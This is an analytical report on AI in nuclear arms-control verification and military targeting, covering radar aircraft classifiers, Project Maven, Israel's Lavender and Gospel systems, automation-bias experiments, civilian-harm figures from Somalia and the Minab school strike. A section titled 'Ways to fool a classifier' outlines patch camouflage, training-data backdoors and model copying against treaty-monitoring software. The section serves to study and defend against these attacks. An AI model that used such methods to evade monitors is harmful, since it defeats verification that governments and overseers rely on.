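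### How well software recognises aircraft

Morić and Korda illustrate the proposed bomber count with software that detected and classified aircraft in radar images of Dyagilevo, an air base in western Russia. Pulella, Sica and colleagues tested this kind of software more systematically in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (2024). The research came largely from the German Aerospace Center, and one team member also helped Morić and Korda with their radar data.

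The team took 60 radar images of five airports, and experienced analysts labeled the aircraft. The team then trained six neural networks to distinguish four types of aircraft from each other and from everything else. The table gives results for the network that did best overall.

| Test images | Average accuracy across all classes | Share found of the most common aircraft type |
|---|---|---|
| From the airports used in training | 95.6% | 98% |
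| From an airport the network had never seen | 79.3% | 85% |
| From winter, after training on other seasons (one airport only) | 59.6% | 53% |

In the last two tests, one mistake could move the average in the middle column by 20 points or more, because the average gives every class equal weight and one class contained a single aircraft. The right-hand column is better evidence and shows the same decline. At the unfamiliar airport, the network found 81 of 95 aircraft of the common type and raised only one false alarm. In winter it missed almost half, probably because snow looks about as bright on radar as an aircraft's tail and fuselage.

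Pulella and colleagues also suspect that the networks learned shortcuts. Aircraft of one type tend to park in the same places, so a network can score well by recognising the parking space. Real monitoring would be harder than these tests, because a treaty monitor would first have to find the aircraft, while the researchers gave the networks small image patches with each aircraft already centred.

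For now, they recommend restricting the task to known aircraft types, known airports and fixed viewing angles. A treaty could provide these conditions, because the host state would declare its air bases and bomber types, and both sides could collect training images in every season. The software would then do well at checking honest declarations, but a state that wanted to hide bombers would send them to places missing from the training images, where the software would be less accurate.

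### Screening ten thousand images

Such software helps mainly by saving analysts' time. For example, suppose a monitoring agency collects 10,000 images, 5 of which show a violation. The software flags 90% of the images that show a violation and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a violation | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Showing nothing wrong | 9,995 | About 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 104 |

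Only about 4% of the flags are correct, but analysts can check 104 images in far less time than 10,000, and will probably find most of the violations. Finding one may be enough, since a single good image gives a government grounds to demand an explanation. If the software's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five violations is 1 in 100,000, or about 2% if it finds only 53% of violations, as with the aircraft in winter.

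A false alarm also does far less damage in verification than in early warning, because nobody has to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. Analysts can order another image, and diplomats can raise the question in private. Under New START, they would have taken it to the joint commission, which expired with the treaty. Without the commission, governments have fewer ways to learn that flagged activity has a harmless explanation.

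The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence. If the violating state finds one method of camouflage that fools the classifier, it can use it at all five sites. Analysts then receive about 100 flags, all of them false. The total would not alert them, because the number of false flags normally varies by about ten between batches. They could check a random sample of the unflagged images, but a sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the five sites. The software can therefore be useless against a careful violator, even if it nearly always catches careless ones.

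### Ways to fool a classifier

Researchers have studied several attacks that could produce this result. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats to AI that analyses satellite images and cites work on the main types.

Patch camouflage is one way to fool an image classifier. An attacker designs a coloured pattern that makes the classifier overlook an object, then paints it on the object or places it nearby. Ordinary camouflage has to fool both people and software, but this pattern only has to fool the software. An analyst who looked at the image would see a bomber with odd paint, but if the software screens out the image, no analyst will look at it.

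Another attack is the backdoor, a form of the data poisoning that also threatens early warning. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the network learns to ignore anything with a certain mark. The network then performs normally in every test that does not include the mark. Treaty software trained on images of the host's own bases is particularly at risk because the host decides what those images show.

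An attacker can also copy a classifier by sending it many images and recording its answers, then test camouflage on the copy until something works. If treaty partners use shared, open software, both can trust that a flag is genuine, but each can also study how to avoid being flagged. If each side keeps its software secret, camouflage is harder to design, but the accused side can more easily dismiss an accusation.

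These attacks are harder to carry out on a real airfield than on a computer. A painted pattern has to work from different angles and in different light, and it may not fool radar. If monitors compared optical and radar images, a cheater would have to defeat both. A treaty could also require plain paint, so that any strange pattern would itself be a violation. There is precedent in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the first American-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons, which prohibited concealment that impeded verification.

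### Finding what a state has not declared

People rather than classifiers made the best-known recent discovery of undeclared nuclear forces. In 2021 outside researchers found that China was building fields with room for about 320 missile silos, more than twice as many as Russia had in operation. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, matched a short clip of an exercise on Chinese state television to satellite images of a desert training area. There he found new silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

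The domes protected the silos from the weather and were also meant to hide them from satellites. But researchers looked for the domes themselves, and within about a month they had found three silo fields elsewhere in northern China. The pictures came from Planet, a company that operates more than 200 satellites, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. American intelligence may well have known about the fields already. If so, its silence would illustrate an advantage of commercial images, which a government can publish without revealing what its own satellites can do.

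Once Kristensen had identified the domes, a classifier could have searched a country for more of them much faster than people. It could hardly have made the first discovery, because nobody would have known to train it on tennis-court domes. Silos are also unusually easy to find, because digging one takes months in open country and removes a lot of earth, about 1,100 cubic metres for an American Minuteman missile.

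The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the agency's original inspection system focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system, and the newer version has no known major failures.

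The IAEA now compares the phase of radar images taken over time to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities between observations, the same method that Morić and Korda propose for warhead storage. This automated change detection relies on the physics of the radar signal and does not need a neural network to recognise what has moved. Machine learning can add a second stage that sorts the changes, so that analysts spend less time on routine ones such as delivery vans.

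A network of about 300 stations monitors compliance with test bans by listening for the sound and shock waves of nuclear explosions and sampling the air for particles. Analysts then work out where a signal came from. Classifiers are well suited to separating nuclear explosions from earthquakes and mine blasts, though they have many harmless events to learn from and very few recent nuclear tests. Baker finds no clear violation of the test-ban treaties and no known major failure of the sensor network. That record is a good argument for remote monitoring, but it is weak evidence about AI because it mostly reflects the work of sensors and trained analysts.

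Satellites cannot detect some of what a treaty might limit, however good the software. They can count the cones on top of a missile, but not determine whether the cones contain nuclear warheads or are decoys. New START's inspectors could use a radiation detector to check an object the host declared non-nuclear. Monitors relying on satellites can only set an upper limit on the number of warheads, by assuming that every cone is one.

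Stored warheads are harder to verify, because New START did not let inspectors into the bunkers and satellites cannot see inside them. Morić and Korda cite estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons. Russia says it keeps them in central storage, away from their launchers, but outsiders cannot currently check this. Satellites have occasionally photographed the guarded convoys that move warheads, but they do not watch any site continuously and would miss most trips. Morić and Korda therefore concede that a state could move or hide a few weapons, but they argue that hiding many would require guards, fences and bunkers, which satellites can find.

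### When monitoring reveals too much

Better monitoring makes cheating harder, but it often does not make arms control agreements easier to reach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state will agree to limits only if it can detect cheating by the other side, but the inspectors or sensors that detect cheating may also reveal weaknesses or the locations of targets, which would help the monitoring side win a war. If this trade-off is severe, any monitoring good enough to satisfy one side is too dangerous for the other, and no agreement is possible.

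Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the first state will keep its promise when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one attempt at secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is what the first state gains if it succeeds in arming, compared with what it gets if the agreement collapses, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

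Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 22%. If satellites and spies can provide that, the state does not need to admit inspectors. Otherwise it has to open up, which can lower *S* because the watching side would do better in a war and so has less to gain from avoiding one. If *S* fell to 5 and nothing else changed, the required chance of detection would rise to 56%. If *S* fell below 3, even certain detection would not be enough.

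Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

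These cases suggest that narrow AI could help states detect violations from their own satellites and so count more kinds of weapons without inspectors. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier. She proposes assessing how a technology affects what a state can monitor by itself, how far the monitored state can demonstrably control what it reveals, and how easy it is to hide violations.

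Image classifiers appear to help verification because they let analysts get through many more satellite pictures. But they can also reveal more than a state agreed to show. A state that opens a silo door can cover sensitive parts, but it cannot control what a rival's software later extracts from thousands of images of the same base, such as how often crews leave and which roads they take. The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers make concealment harder. Software can find faint tracks in sand, but a painted pattern can cause it to miss a bomber.

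Morić and Korda reply that a satellite hundreds of kilometres away cannot measure a warhead's dimensions or identify its materials, so the host reveals less than it would to an inspector standing beside the warhead. This answers the fear of losing design secrets but does less to ease the fear of attack. After Ukrainian drones struck bombers at Russian air bases in June 2025, Moscow may be reluctant to park its aircraft in the open with identifying codes on their wings, even though the locations of the bases are already well known.

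A classifier could be reliable enough to verify a treaty but far too unreliable to guide a disarming strike. Loss argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle* (2019) that image recognition falls well short of the certainty such a strike would need. A treaty monitor, however, can succeed by catching one violation in five. This gap may shrink if better sensors expose hidden forces, as Gottemoeller thought possible in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021).

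### Technology or political will

New START expired for political reasons rather than for lack of a better AI classifier. Russia suspended it mainly over American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year without any verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that he apparently had not replied when the treaty ran out. China refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks for now, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

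According to a presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, satellites did not cause the political decisions behind the first American-Soviet arms control agreements, but made verification possible once both governments wanted it. SALT II is stronger evidence of the importance of political will. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, yet both sides kept to its terms until 1986, relying mainly on satellites and other intelligence far cruder than today's.

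In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START "naive" because they did not trust Russia to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents of arms control are so influential because governments refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them. If so, software that detects more violations without inspectors could weaken the opponents' case and make an agreement easier to ratify.

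Even a perfect AI classifier could deter cheating only if governments acted on the violations it found. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a higher chance of detection deters cheating only because the other side then withdraws the benefits of the deal.

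States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make a deal possible. Cheap remote monitoring would be most valuable at such a moment, when governments want to move quickly but have not yet agreed to admit each other's inspectors.

Better image recognition may not help much in verifying limits on the weapons Washington most wants to restrict. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Russia's short-range nuclear warheads should be the top priority in new talks. Those warheads are kept in closed bunkers, where image recognition helps least.

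## Identifying targets and sparing civilians

Image recognition that can count bombers for a treaty can also identify targets, and armed forces mostly use it for that. Supporters expect it to save civilians. An officer who can see that a family has just walked into a building can hold fire, and if software detects a hospital beside a weapons store, planners can choose a smaller bomb or cancel the strike.

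The law of war sets three main rules for attackers. They must aim only at fighters and military objects, take precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. The third rule, called proportionality, permits some civilian deaths, so a lawful strike can kill civilians even when it hits exactly what the crew aimed at.

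### Where software enters the targeting cycle

American planners divide the pursuit of a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly where the target is, and "assess" means checking afterwards what the strike did. A mistake at any step can harm civilians.

| Step | How civilians come to harm | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An ordinary truck looks like a military one | Compare it with thousands of examples and show how close the match is |
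| Fix | An old record gives the wrong use for a building | Flag records that conflict with recent images |
| Track | People arrive after the last check | Watch the video for anyone who comes near |
| Target | Planners miss a clinic next door or choose too large a bomb | Search for protected sites and estimate the blast |
| Engage | The scene changes while the weapon is on its way | Warn the crew in time to divert it |
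| Assess | Nobody counts the civilian dead | Compare images from before and after, and collect local reports |

In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina tried out part of this sequence with AI. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Such software makes finding and firing faster, but protecting civilians depends more on the steps in between, which need different tools.

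Palantir, Maven's main contractor, showed some of those tools at an AI exhibition in Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes its Collateral Concern Check, which searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always covers the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian sites. Entries can be out of date, so Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone-location data, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. A related program, Target Workbench, has optional AI that looks through such material for signs of civilians, and a person then confirms or rejects each sign.

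The user decides how wide an area to search, which data to use and how often to repeat the check. A commander in a hurry could search a small area using one old list and record that the check found nothing. The check also can't find a school that is missing from the data. Outdated data may have contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

### The humanitarian case

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because a machine feels no fear or anger and has no need to shoot first to save itself. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if Arkin is right. Their reasons also matter for decision-support software, because they concern how people use permission to kill.

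A more modest proposal leaves the decision to people and uses software to address the usual causes of civilian deaths, such as mistaken identity and unnoticed bystanders. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, set it out in their 2022 report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. A study of military decision-making by HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, cites the report.

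Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces do this. She would like software to model how a weapon would damage essential civilian infrastructure, given local building materials and terrain. Her support deserves some weight because her organisation doesn't sell software or fight wars. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to find out who lives near a target.

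The case that AI can help spare civilians is most convincing for checks that people lack time to do. News reports, videos and aid workers' messages may show that families have moved into an empty factory, but a targeting team can't review all of them before each strike. Software can search them in minutes. It can help without being very accurate, provided that a person checks what it finds, because a false report of civilians usually only delays the strike.

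David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes the tools. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better checks could give commanders that assurance sooner. Commanders would then approve more strikes, since the slow approvals had also limited the number.

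### How accurate Maven is

The published measurements of Maven's accuracy are old and come from tests that are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an early success from the first combat trials. Katrina Manson's book on the project gives far worse figures for the first models in unfamiliar terrain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In 2024, Bloomberg published the only direct comparison between Maven and people, which the news site Nordot relays.

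| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| First combat trials in the Middle East, from December 2017 | About 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, after one week |
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, and at times below 10% |
| Recognising a tank | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, and Maven in snow 30% |

Snow also caused problems for the radar aircraft classifier that Pulella and colleagues tested. Maven's models have changed a great deal since these tests, so the figures probably understate what it can do now. There seems to be no newer public comparison of Maven with analysts.

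GZERO Media (2026), citing an interview with Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett cite a much higher claim by the US command for the Middle East, that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct. Manson warns that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

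The 60% figure is the share of tanks that the software recognised. It leaves out the error that matters most to civilians, which is how often the software mistook something like a tractor for a tank. Suppose a town has 990 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones. Software that recognises 60% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones will produce 6 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones. A tired analyst who approves them all would endanger about three civilian vehicles for every military one.

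AI can also detect an object correctly and still contribute to the deaths of people who may have been civilians. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. That night, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the men inside as farm labourers going home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody established who was in it.

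### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

AI can make each strike more accurate and still increase total harm if it also leads to more strikes. If AI cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 10% to 5% but raises the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, the number that hit the wrong target rises from 10 to 50. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep that number at 10.

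Strikes on correct targets also kill bystanders. The table adds two assumptions to the same example: strikes on wrong targets kill an average of four civilians each, and strikes on correct targets kill an average of 0.5.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI that never picks a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong strikes | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Civilians killed by wrong strikes | 40 | 200 | 0 |
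| Civilians killed by correct strikes | 45 | 475 | 500 |
| All civilian deaths | 85 | 675 | 500 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Each strike kills fewer civilians on average, but nearly eight times as many civilians die in total because there are so many more strikes. With these numbers, more than about 126 strikes would cancel out the benefit of better accuracy. Even software that never picked a wrong target would leave 500 civilians dead, because identifying targets correctly doesn't protect people who live next door to a real target.

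The comparison would be unfair if the extra strikes replaced something worse. An air force that quickly destroys an enemy's artillery may save a town from months of shelling or a ground assault, and supporters can reasonably ask critics to count the deaths this prevents. But that benefit comes from winning sooner, and the accuracy of each strike is not evidence that a war will be shorter.

### Somalia before and after Maven

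In November 2026, Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, examined whether civilian harm in Somalia had fallen as promised. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces, and its first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007. Bot Mutiny gives the study's figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

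| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. If the death rate had stayed at 0.39 per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher death rate accounts for the other 19 deaths.

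Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the limits on attacks against al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group in Somalia. CounterVortex's *US air-strikes target Shabaab ‘encampment’* (2018) dates the change to March 2017. President Donald Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". The administration relaxed the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

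The looser rules were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period. Comparing only those months with 2018 would better isolate Maven's effect, because the rules would be roughly the same in both periods, though nine months may contain too few strikes for a firm conclusion. Even in the full comparison, the rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is based on roughly 9 harmful strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With so few cases, the rise could easily be due to chance.

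The choice of period also affects the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites other Airwars figures of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 alleged actions under the two presidents before Trump, and at least 134 in 276 during his first term. By these counts, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49.

Other organisations count far fewer deaths. New America, a Washington think tank, found between 6 and 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with 2 to 8 civilians reported killed. The counts probably differ because some groups require more evidence than others. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a stricter count of 91 to 167 deaths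 since 2007, including only those that the US military has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The study's minimum of 104 deaths in just four years is higher than Airwars' minimum for the whole period, which suggests that the study includes weaker reports.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without AI. Supporters predict that the software will reduce civilian harm, and they still have to explain why the study's figures show no fall in Somalia, one of the first places where the US military used it. Palantir said in response to the investigation that its technology is critical to deterrence, avoiding wars and protecting civilians, but the figures needed to show this are classified.

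The conditions were also poor for a fair test. Colin Carroll, who ran Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, which would make it a convenient place to try out immature software, although people who lived under the drones would not have seen the risks as low.

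DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the US command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 and has carried out a record number of strikes since. Without this information, it is harder to count the dead, and outsiders can't test whether Maven has improved.

Poor damage assessment may also make the software less accurate. The US military has confirmed 5 civilian deaths from its actions in Somalia, compared with at least 91 in Airwars' stricter count. If engineers trained a program on official records to predict civilian harm, its estimates would be too low, because those records suggest that strikes almost never kill civilians. The humanitarian tools therefore depend on honest investigations of deaths. The Trump administration has tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center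 of Excellence, which develops training to reduce civilian harm, but Congress would have to change the law first.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel used AI decision-support systems on a much larger scale in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, while Lavender searches intelligence databases for people who may belong to armed groups. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and from a later Washington Post investigation.

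Critics say the systems turned human approval into a formality. According to a research paper quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts, but would have no time to examine the evidence for any of them.

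The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and comply with the law of armed conflict. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the early claim that these decisions took seconds was probably wrong. Drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

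That defence moves responsibility from the software to the rules, and the reported rules were permissive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Washington Post found that Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes after exhausting a list of Hamas targets that had taken years to compile. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Even if Lavender identified every target correctly, 100 strikes on such operatives could kill 1,500 civilians within that limit.

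Both sides' accounts could be partly true. Analysts may have examined some names closely and others hardly at all, and the public evidence doesn't show how many fell into each group. Gaza is therefore poor evidence of how often the software identified the wrong person, but better evidence of what commanders do with a tool that finds targets quickly when they already want more of them. They can use the extra capacity to choose targets with fewer civilians nearby or to strike more, and the reporting on Gaza suggests they struck more.

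### Whether soldiers defer to the machine

The claim about 20-second approvals assumes that the operators have automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested how Israeli military personnel respond to such a system. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 participants decided whether to approve strikes.

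In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detail about the underlying information. The team found no evidence of automation bias and strong evidence of the opposite, algorithm aversion.

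The result is a strong reason not to treat rubber-stamping as an established fact about military AI. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the assumption so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence. He also urges caution because this is a single study. The reader who quoted the Lavender figures on Schneier's blog suggested that participants may have acted differently because researchers were studying them. Nobody would die because of their answers, either, and a soldier who has already reviewed hundreds of names that week may behave differently.

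The comparison is also limited because soldiers who trust human intelligence officers too much could trust software less and still approve far too many strikes. If explanations make people as willing to accept the software's targets as an officer's, people will approve more strikes. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but more approvals are good for civilians only if the targets are right.

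Kahn and colleagues come closer to measuring mistakes because they knew which advice was wrong. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the aircraft-recognition task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 members of the public, and compared the cadets with 702 of those people who were similar in age and education. On the easier tasks, where participants could check the answer themselves, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI.

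The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44% of all trials with AI advice, about the same share as the public. This measure can't separate people who distrusted the software from people who were confident in their first answer. The cadets also had no combat experience, and the researchers could not test for the error that Skitka and colleagues had found, in which people miss something because the machine did not point it out.

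Civilians can also die because operators trust a military system too little. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed them.

These experiments suggest that people are less likely to simply defer to AI than critics feared, at least when they are trained and have time to think, but they don't cover the conditions in which deference would be most likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so staying alert for Maven's mistakes may become harder as it improves. They also warn that an army could order its staff to trust software more than it deserves.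 Following that order would not be automation bias, but it could kill civilians too.

### When lawful targets become plentiful

Shany and Shereshevsky think a more profound danger comes from lawful targets. The law of war doesn't require an army to attack every target it legally can. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every target. Software removes much of that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year.

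Every one of those targets could be lawful, and the total destruction could still far exceed what the law's drafters expected. The proportionality rule does not prevent this, because it applies to each attack separately. If each of 100 strikes may lawfully kill two civilians, so may each of 18,000, and the rule does not require anyone to count the total deaths.

The moral restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve is easy to find in soldiers' accounts. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an American fighter pilot, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions in a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the law and his rules of engagement allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman decided not to, because the bombs would have destroyed nearby houses and the enemy fire was not doing much damage. A gunship with more suitable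 weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Cantwell already knew the buildings were lawful targets, so software that identified them faster would have given him no new information.

Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies. One is a presumption that a strike is unlawful if software helped select the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target has high value. Shereshevsky admits that states would argue over what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians, which would put those civilians in greater danger.

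He also acknowledges that the restraint argument rests on theory. Nobody knows whether Israel would have destroyed less of Gaza without its AI systems or attacked just as widely, within the limits of what people could do. Somalia fits the theory in one respect, since strikes more than doubled after Maven arrived, but the looser rules would also explain the increase. Dorsey and Moffett ask why about 1,700 civilians were reported killed in the Iran war of 2026 if the systems are so precise. Their question is fair, but the death toll alone isn't enough to answer it, because nobody can observe the same war without AI.

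### Civilian harm and the risk of a larger war

Most of the civilian deaths in these cases have little bearing on the risk of catastrophic war. Halving civilian deaths in Somalia would be very valuable in itself but would not change the chance of a nuclear exchange. It might even encourage governments to use force more often, if they came to expect few civilian deaths.

A mistaken strike can matter more when it hits another great power. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China suspended military contacts with the United States. A program that compared target lists with current street maps might well have caught the error. This is the best example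 of how tools for protecting civilians could also prevent a dangerous crisis. But such strikes are rare, and this one did not lead to fighting.

In a war between great powers, commanders might not use these tools. Deptula said he would not need them against a Chinese force invading Taiwan, when there could be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An unnamed Pentagon official disagreed and told the magazine that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send American weapons off course. The official thought anything that made such a disaster even slightly less terrible was worth considering.

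Deptula's own example shows that a strike can spare civilians and still raise the risk of nuclear war. He says the high-value target in a war with China would be the commander of its strategic rocket forces, deep in a bunker where "collateral damage is not an issue". A strike on that bunker might kill no civilians, but the commander's forces include China's land-based nuclear missiles, and Beijing could take the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

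## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The missiles apparently hit the building that planners had targeted, but the planners had the wrong information about it. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the US military would presumably use the same target database in a war with China or Russia.

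### What hit the school

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, says the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran.

Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A stray missile would not explain that pattern. A UN fact-finding mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

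Accounts of the morning differ. Just Security counts three missiles, while Airwars counts at least two. The provincial governor put the attack at 10:45, an hour after the bombing of Iran began, but Hazrati (2026), in the Iranian newspaper Etemad, gives 11:20. A resident told Amnesty International that staff began calling parents at about 10:00 to collect their children. Just Security reports that the principal called parents after the first missile hit and moved the pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile struck. It is still unknown whether anyone on the American side knew the result of the first hit before the others landed.

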